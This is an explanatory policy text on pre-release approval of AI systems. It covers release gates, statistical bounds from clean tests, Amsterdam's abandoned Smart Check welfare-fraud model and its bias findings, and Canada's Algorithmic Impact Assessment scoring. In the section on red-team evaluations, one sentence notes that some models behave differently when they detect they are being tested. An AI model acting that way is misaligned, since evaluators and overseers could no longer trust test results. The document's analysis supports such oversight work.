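# Pre-release approval of AI systems and the people they affect

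## What a release decision consists of

Pre-release approval of AI means that someone must agree to a system before anyone uses it on people. The system might pick welfare applications for a fraud check, read X-rays, drive a taxi or answer questions from the public. The organisation that builds it is the developer (the "provider" in European Union law), and the organisation that uses it on people is the deployer. A city that builds and uses its own fraud model is both. An affected person is anyone whose safety, rights or opportunities the system can change, even if they neither use it nor chose it. Examples include a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi and a welfare applicant who never learns that a model scored their application.

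Governments required pre-release approval for drugs and aircraft long before AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, retells the 1937 disaster that led to the American drug rules. The S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, and shipped 633 crates after its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

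### Five parts

Five questions describe any release decision:

1. Who decides?
2. What evidence do they need?
3. Against what limit do they judge it?
4. What say do affected people have?
5. What happens after release?

Massengill alone decided to release the drug, based on evidence about its taste and smell, and applied no limit on toxicity. Patients had no say. After the release, nearly every inspector and chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the remaining bottles.

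A release gate is a rule that keeps a system out of use until a named person or body has approved it against stated conditions. The approver may be a company executive, a city council, a private certifier or a government agency. *Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. A release decision can also settle the form of release, called the release condition. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers, open it to the public, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The release condition matters a good deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

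The simplest kind of evidence is test results. An impact assessment is broader. It is a structured account, written before the system is used, of whom the system may harm, how, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. It also matters who designs the tests. For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design them together, which leaves the manufacturer less room to pick tests it expects to pass.

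Approval can also turn out to be wrong, or go out of date. In 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX planes, a type it had certified years before, until they could be inspected. Organizations that deploy AI can likewise monitor errors, hear complaints and switch a system off. Some releases are provisional from the start, like that of the welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam tested and then abandoned.

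### Approval beforehand, liability afterwards

The law can also let a developer or deployer release a system without prior approval, on its own judgement, and hold it liable for damage. The firm can then be sued if the system injures someone. Regulators can add fines and orders once a breach is discovered.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that liability works for the activities behind ordinary accident lawsuits, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraint. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) explains why neither is enough alone. A regulator knows too little about the risks to set the right precautions in every case. A firm that fears only lawsuits takes too little care,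 because victims may never sue and the firm may be unable to pay them in full. In the model, society generally does best by using both.

AI makes each of these weaknesses worse. Victims have trouble tracing a harm to a particular design choice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) adds that people may not notice the harm at all, in which case they cannot sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), however, argues that checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, so remedies after the harm deserve more attention than they get.

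The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, would rely on the courts. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that litigation shows, case by case, which capabilities and uses cause real injury, and that industry standards can grow out of that record. This works best where injuries are visible and money can repair them, but in 1937 the information came from patients' deaths, which money could not repair.

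### Two possible errors

A release decision can go wrong by releasing a harmful system or by withholding a beneficial one. Suppose a hospital is considering triage software that reads nurses' notes on people arriving at the emergency department and marks each person as urgent or able to wait. If the hospital releases a bad tool, someone having a heart attack is left in the waiting room because the software marked them as able to wait. The same thing happens if the hospital rejects a good tool that would have caught the heart attack, but then nobody ever finds out that the tool would have helped.

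An official who fears blame has reason to refuse approval, because patients injured by a tool can be identified and may hire a lawyer, while those whom a missing tool would have saved don't know who they are. The developer has reason to press for release, because it loses a sale with every refusal. The gains and harms often fall on different people. For example, a fraud model may save taxpayers money while putting a wrongly flagged applicant through an investigation.

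Opponents of licensing worry most that it will keep models from being released. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) objects even to informal government vetting, arguing that it leaves firms unsure how much officials will influence their decisions to deploy. AEI adds that a licensing regime can come to protect established companies from competition.

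Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the trade-off into a formula. (Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave.) Releasing is the cheaper course, on average, when

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay.

If an unsafe release is L times as bad as a delay, the rule is to release the system only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. Someone who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad should require odds no higher than 1 to 100. The rule doesn't specify who chooses L, and a patient, a hospital director and a software vendor would probably choose different values.

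### A limit for the tool or a standard for the hospital

The hospital could adopt a quantitative safety threshold, a number that the tool must meet before release. For example, of the patients who need urgent care, the tool may mark no more than 1 in 1,000 as able to wait. Alternatively, the hospital could follow a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation identifies, handles and reviews risks but doesn't limit the risk of any given product. The hospital would then put a named doctor in charge, list the ways the tool could fail, train nurses to overrule it, log its mistakes and review the log every quarter. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of this type, has objectives ranging from accountability and transparency to sufficient expertise in AI (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

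The same tool can pass under one approach and fail under the other. A tool that misses 1 urgent patient in 50 fails the threshold. It might still pass a management audit if the hospital had recorded the misses, added what safeguards it could, and formally accepted the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A tool that misses 1 in 2,000 meets the threshold, even at a hospital where nobody would notice if a software update made it ten times worse. A threshold also protects only against what it counts. The overall miss rate could be very low even if the misses were concentrated among patients who speak little English.

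Even when the failure rate is low, the number of people harmed depends on how much the system is used. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. With 10,000 urgent patients a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten missed patients a year on average. Expected harm is the number of harmful attempts or events, times the probability that each succeeds, times the harm when it does.

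Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or further review. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ability is only a proxy for risk. It captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out circumstances that make harm more or less likely, such as who is trying to misuse the model.

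### Degrees of participation

Patients could help choose the 1 in 1,000, or decide whether the hospital should use the tool at all. The hospital can tell them about it, consult them, share the decision with them, or give them a veto.

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government's Model Cities programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, created the classic version of this scale. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight rungs by how far citizens determine the outcome. Arnstein did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. On these rungs, citizens may sit on committees and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On Arnstein's ladder, citizens first have real power at partnership, and they have more at delegated power and the most at citizen control.

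The article's examples show that practice can vary widely within a single rung. In New Haven, officials held a large meeting on a grant proposal they had already drafted and asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. The planners learned something they had not known, although the residents could not have insisted that they act on it.

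Philadelphia's residents went further and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. No plan could go to the city council until their organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences, though federal law still gave the council the final decision.

Public bodies now often use a later scale from the International Association of Public Participation, with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, the agency makes the decision at every level except empower, and that level is often unavailable because agencies generally may not delegate their authority. Similarly, a public hospital could easily hand out leaflets, hold a meeting or put patients on the approval committee, but it might need a change in the law before a patients' council could block the tool. Such a council could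 also make the withholding error, which would harm patients who are not on it.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the hospital runs the tool on past cases and finds no failures. Surgeons used to report their clean records as "zero mortality", but Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication absent from a finite series of patients can still happen. The hospital needs to know how high the tool's failure rate could be, given its clean record.

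Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The tool gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

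p ≈ 3/n

When a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. The bound is 1 percent after 300 clean trials and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. Any system with a failure rate above the bound had less than a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

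A release gate can use the upper bound on a system's error rate directly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that software should process documents automatically only if this bound is no higher than a tolerable rate the workflow's owner has chosen. Meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 relevant trials without an error. The triage limit concerns only urgent patients, so if one arrival in twenty is urgent, the hospital needs records of about 60,000 arrivals.

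Drug-safety analysts also apply the rule within groups defined by traits such as age and sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. If only 300 of 30,000 test patients are over 85, the bound for people over 85 is 1 percent, a hundred times higher than the bound for all test patients.

Kaur applied this to AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent, and a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass it without a failure 59 percent of the time. How bad each of the two errors would be also affects how large the test must be. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 needs 915 clean trials to favour a failure rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs 92,097.

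*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule is pessimistic, and that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several of its bounds, such as one for each component of a system.

A larger problem for AI is that the derivation assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies. If each family has ten members whose results have a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. Resemblance to real use matters even more, because failures may occur only in a kind of case that is rare in the test and common in use. A clean test then sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use. For example, a triage tool that made no errors on summer records might make them constantly during flu season.

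Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

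Finally, someone has to look for the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the investigators searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the hospital never follows up the people it sent home, its count of missed emergencies will be zero however many the tool misses.

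## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, tested and then abandoned

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Dutch authorities had a bad record with such software. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of families claiming childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better.

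A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new application and can send doubtful ones to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, call the applicant in, or visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs, and the city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of them. With Smart Check, officials hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those investigated. People who receive too much must pay it back, and one city document projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

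### Fifteen inputs and a cut-off

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, among them the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' own tests. The designers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what had raised a score.

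People still made the decisions after the system flagged an application. According to the city's public description of it, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a colleague carried out the investigation, and someone from the income department decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn to repeat the investigators' mistakes. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned of this, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training cases also differed considerably from the ordinary welfare population. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

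### The Participation Council's advice

In late 2021 city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The staff explained the model's purpose, its data and their analysis of bias, and took questions. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," recalled Anke van der Vliet, who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

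In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. The members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, they also objected that treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

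The city followed the advice that could improve the model, but not the advice to stop. The developers removed age and other inputs that might discriminate, shortened the list of inputs, and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. No change to the inputs could answer the objection that the problem was too small to justify scoring everyone. Other advisers, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project.

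The Council then ended its involvement. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have agreed, because they had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. In Arnstein's terms, the city had consulted the members, because they could get an input removed but had no vote on whether the project went ahead.

### A test without consequences

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged. Their findings had no effect on the applicants, so the city could count wrong flags before they harmed anyone.

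In testing, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city also compared the model with its caseworkers' past decisions, which organisations rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

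### One model, four measures of fairness

Whether a model is biased depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants (statistical parity compares these shares) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
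| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants whose forms had no errors, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged by mistake. A lawyer for either group could therefore cite a correct figure from the table to argue that the model was biased against their clients.

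The conflict comes from a difference between the groups. Let b be the share of a group whose applications really do warrant investigation. Every wrong flag is one of the flags, and every wrong flag also falls on someone with nothing to investigate. The false positive share can therefore be written in two ways:

flagged share × false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − b)

The model flags 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants, and 39.60 percent of those flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants. Dividing that by the false positive rate of 25.86 percent shows that about 53 percent of Dutch applicants do not warrant investigation and about 47 percent do. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives about 60 percent who do. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags 209 of the 470 who warrant investigation and 137 of the 530 who do not. Of 1,000 non-Dutch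 applicants, it wrongly flags 177 of the 403 who do not warrant investigation.

If the flagged share and the false discovery rate are the same for both groups, the left side of the equation is also the same for both. But the true rates differ, and so does 1 − b. The false positive rates must therefore differ too, however the model is adjusted, unless it makes no wrong flags at all.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency. But even with a false positive share of 13.70 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would still be 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation would be more likely to be flagged.

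Better predictions can reduce bias on every measure at once. A perfect model would make no wrong flags, which would close three of the gaps, and it would narrow the gap in flagged shares from 18 percentage points to 13. Trade-offs arise when a developer can't remove errors and has to redistribute them. Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

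The "true" rates are also questionable. They are based on the city's own labels, and at 47 and 60 percent they are so high that they probably describe people whom caseworkers had already singled out. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that explains part of the difference between the groups. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that a researcher named Goedhart completed at the city in October 2020, well before the first test. Goedhart found that formulas for making algorithms fairer don't always work, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

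### Reweighting the past

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. Among applicants who had not, they did the reverse. Training therefore penalized the model more for wrongly flagging a non-Western applicant, and the model learned to avoid that error. Because nationality was not an input, the model could do this only by changing how it treated characteristics correlated with nationality.

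The model now passed the city's chosen bias test, with almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city had made passing the bias test a condition for release. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said.

Other gaps had widened, with the difference in false discovery rates growing substantially. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children.

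Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, for example. He added that if the city fixed that, the model might still treat migrant women in certain postcodes unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also rejected the idea that data on past behaviour could justify judgements about what citizens would do next.

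### The live pilot

Sources disagree about when the pilot began. Officials had set a date in March 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center story. The city's case study dates the pilot from April to August, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023. Council member Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

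The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations had mostly increased, although the model was meant to reduce them.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low. The model was trained on cases of which more than half warranted investigation, and was then applied to a population in which far fewer did. If only 70 of 1,000 new applications warranted investigation, and the model had the same error rates as the original version had for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240. Lighthouse Reports judged that the city could easily have fixed this by raising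 the cut-off, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 17 percent of the women and 14 percent of the men. The margin of error on that 3-point gap would be about plus or minus 3.5 points, so the model might have had no bias between the sexes. If the groups were unequal in size, the margin would be wider. A pilot of this size could reveal a large disparity but was unlikely to establish whether a moderate one was real.

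### Did the model beat the caseworkers?

Published accounts conflict on how well the model performed. According to Open Research Amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model's performance had deteriorated since the earlier test, and that the applications it flagged were barely more likely to be worth investigating than those caseworkers flagged.

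A drop in the model's performance since the earlier test would fit the city's account, since a model can get worse and still beat the old method. The rest is hard to reconcile with that account. If investigations rise and the share that find something stays about the same, more people go through an investigation that finds nothing. Perhaps one side counted wrong flags before the enforcement employee's check and the other counted them after it, but that is a guess.

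The journalists' version is better supported, because they published their method and data, while the city's case study gives no figures for its claim. But their evidence also has weaknesses. Privacy law barred them from seeing individual records, so city staff ran the tests and sent back totals, and the staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. It is also unclear what the model was compared with. In the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their earlier screening for comparison.

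Outsiders seldom learn even this much about public-sector AI. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations cover public-sector AI in use. Anyone relying on Amsterdam's register would still be misled, because the Smart Check entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but keeps the pre-pilot claim that it can judge applications better than staff.

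### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that the model inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city had needed to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. After a technical session in March 2024, the council agreed on 17 April to end both the pilot and further development.

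No statistical test can show with certainty that a model is unbiased. As with the hospital's clean record, more cases can only narrow the range of possible bias. A usable limit would have specified a measure, a largest acceptable gap and a level of confidence, but Amsterdam had specified only the measure. The regional audit office noticed this while the city was still evaluating the pilot, and urged the city executive (the mayor and aldermen) to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias the city should seek. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply of 10 October, the executive accepted the recommendation and promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval.

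The city had done well by the standards of good management. The audit office found that the city's framework for algorithms, though unfinished, sufficiently addressed 49 of 61 relevant risks. Smart Check had gone through a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and several other reviews. But the alderman could not tell from the framework or the reviews how large a gap between men and women was too large.

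### Which check caught what

The 2022 bias test revealed the original model's errors without harming applicants, and it also revealed bias among caseworkers. A reweighted model then passed the test but went wrong within months. The test could not detect a bias against parents because nobody had set it up to measure one.

The Participation Council flagged the use of age, which the developers had thought acceptable. Its members were also right that the system might discriminate, though nobody seems to have foreseen that it would disadvantage Dutch applicants and women. Their argument about proportionality did not depend on data from the model. De Zwart made a similar argument a year later. He also warned that a correction for one group may not protect others, which fits the worsening position of parents.

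The pilot was the only check that showed how the reweighted model behaved with new applicants, and the only one that could put people through a needless investigation. The city might have avoided this risk by repeating the consequence-free test on new applications and leaving the real screening to caseworkers until it had the results.

### Success or a late answer

The city's defenders can argue that the process worked, because officials tested the model, published its details, gave journalists unusual access, and stopped when the results were poor. De Koning, who joined the team after the reweighting, told the reporters that the city's approach was to "see if it was going to work" rather than to insist that it must. Compared with the childcare scandal, the harm was small and short-lived. The test showed that the city's caseworkers were biased too, which the city would probably not have learned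 if it had stopped in March 2022.

But the people whom the model would score had said no 20 months before the alderman did. Van der Vliet said that the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the Council had opposed the pilot. In the meantime the city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker wondered whether it could have hired people to speak with residents instead. Open Research Amsterdam's claim that citizen participation "played a crucial role" is fair for the changes to the model's inputs. But the Council's advice had no visible effect on whether the city proceeded until a pilot, an outside expert and the prospect of political criticism also gave the city reasons to stop. The Participation Council has since been dissolved. Under rules from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), its successor, a board of benefit clients and their organisations,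 may give advice without being asked, but it too can only advise.

After abandoning Smart Check, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and replied that the Council had always said so. A draft letter to the council from about spring 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards on human judgement: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. The caseworkers did not have to pass the test that Smart Check had failed. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

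## Impact assessments in the Canadian and US governments

Amsterdam never decided how much bias was acceptable. The Canadian government gives its automated systems a numerical score before release, but the score only determines how much checking a system needs, and even the highest score doesn't bar a system from release.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into use. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal administration. The directive, in force since 2019, covers software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or a study permit. It excludes systems in test environments.

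### The questionnaire

The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated May 2026). A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department publishes the second set of answers as the final result.

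The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Officials rate the decision's effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, each on a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and estimate how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible. Many other questions are technical, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it draws on several sources of data. The mitigation questions cover bias tests, audit trails, privacy and appeals. Officials must also state whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will harm, though they may answer no if they explain why.

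### From points to duties

Answers carry points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score of at most 77. The department then works out its current score:

- With a mitigation score below 80 percent of the maximum, current score = raw impact score.
- With a mitigation score of 80 percent or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

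Dividing the current score by 169 gives a percentage. Level I runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100. Because 80 percent of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, with no partial deduction for fewer.

The table shows the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the directive. The Treasury Board has since amended that text, but the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

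| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of the system | As Level III |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human | A human |
| Explanation | General account, published | Given to each client who is refused | As Level II | As Level II |
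| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

Only Levels III and IV have a full release gate. Some duties apply at every level, including bias testing, monitoring and legal advice.

### A benefits system, step by step

Suppose a department builds a model that reads applications for a rent subsidy and recommends approval or refusal. The official guide gives the maximum score for each section but not the points for each answer, so the scores in this example are invented.

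| Section | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 7 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 33 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 92 | 169 |

The department also has 58 mitigation points, which is 75 percent of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. The system's current score is 92, or 54 percent, which puts it at Level III. An official must make the final decision on each application, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

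The department then adds a documented process for testing its data for bias and a way for applicants to challenge decisions. Each measure earned 2 points in an older version of the tool, which Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* used for an unemployment benefits model. If each still earns 2 points, the mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5 percent, the current score falls to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46 percent, and the system drops to Level II. Because the department has made the system somewhat safer, the system no longer needs a human decision or the deputy head's approval.

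The department could also reach Level II without adding any safeguards. In the older version, a system gained 4 risk points if it used data from multiple sources and 4 more if it exchanged data with other IT systems. If the rent model did neither, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50 percent, which is Level II, even though a family wrongly refused the subsidy would lose as much as before.

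### Gaps in the scoring

The data section can add more points than the impact section. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36 percent, and would stay at Level II unless it scored about 25 more points in other sections. Most systems with such serious effects probably would score that many, since they tend to use personal data. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a human will make the final decision when a system could ruin someone's life.

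Officials who do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. A team that has never studied how long a wrong refusal affects a family therefore gets fewer points than one that has found the effects last for years.

Consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consults nobody can still earn 67 points (87 percent) and receive the full deduction. A Canadian department would have to describe how it handled an objection like the one from Amsterdam's Participation Council, but the objection would not stop the project.

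### One unemployment benefits model, two assessments

Canada's Employment Insurance programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, because employers and claimants send in new information after a claim begins. Employment and Social Development Canada, the department in charge, built a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases with no predicted change and send the rest to officers.

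Employment and Social Development Canada assessed what appears to be the same model twice. The earlier assessment, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, used version 0.9.1 of the tool and gave the model 27 points, which put it at Level II. Under version 0.10.0, the model scored 30 points but was put at Level I, so the boundary between the levels must have moved. Level II required a peer review and a notice to clients, which Level I did not.

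Some answers also changed between the two assessments. Officials first reported that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points, but later reported that it was not. They also first described the model as replacing a human decision, and later as supporting an officer.

Officials rated the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact" in both assessments. The earlier form describes the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more. The department put the median loss at $300 and the average at $900, which is a lot of money for someone without a job. The later form describes the same worst case but omits the amounts.

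The accuracy figure is ambiguous. Officials wrote that about 10 percent of recalculations change the benefit, and that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90 percent accuracy. If they meant that 90 percent of the claims marked "no change" really have no change, the model does no better than closing claims at random, because about 90 percent of all claims have no change. If they meant that the model recognises 90 percent of the unchanged claims, the figure leaves out the people whose claims it wrongly closes. Neither reading gives the share of underpaid claims that the model closes, which is what an underpaid claimant would want to know.

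As safeguards, agents made random spot checks, and an officer would redo the calculation if a client asked about their file. But clients who receive no notice have little reason to ask. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government for either assessment. In the later one, it used the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload to justify its ratings for the duration of the effects, for rights and freedoms, and for equality and dignity.

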